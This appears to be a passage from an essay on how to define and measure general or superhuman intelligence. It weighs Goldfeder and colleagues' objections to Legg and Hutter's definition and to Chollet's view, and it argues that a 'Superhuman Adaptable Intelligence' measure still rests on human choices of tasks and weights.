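Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well across all computable environments. That is a good reason not to make it an engineering goal, but a scale can be useful even if no system can reach its top. They also call Chollet's position inconsistent because he describes human intelligence as "general" only in a limited sense. This objection is mainly to the word, and his measure would work just as well without it.

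Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that the human brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The reply seems right for measuring systems, since testers can grade only what a system learns with the resources it has.

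Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence also depends on people. Its definition requires a system to "exceed humans", and somebody has to decide which tasks are important. Testers can compare how quickly two systems adapt to a task that no person can do, such as decoding brain scans, without any human score. To combine many tasks into one grade, they would still have to choose the tasks and their weights, and they would probably choose tasks that matter to people.
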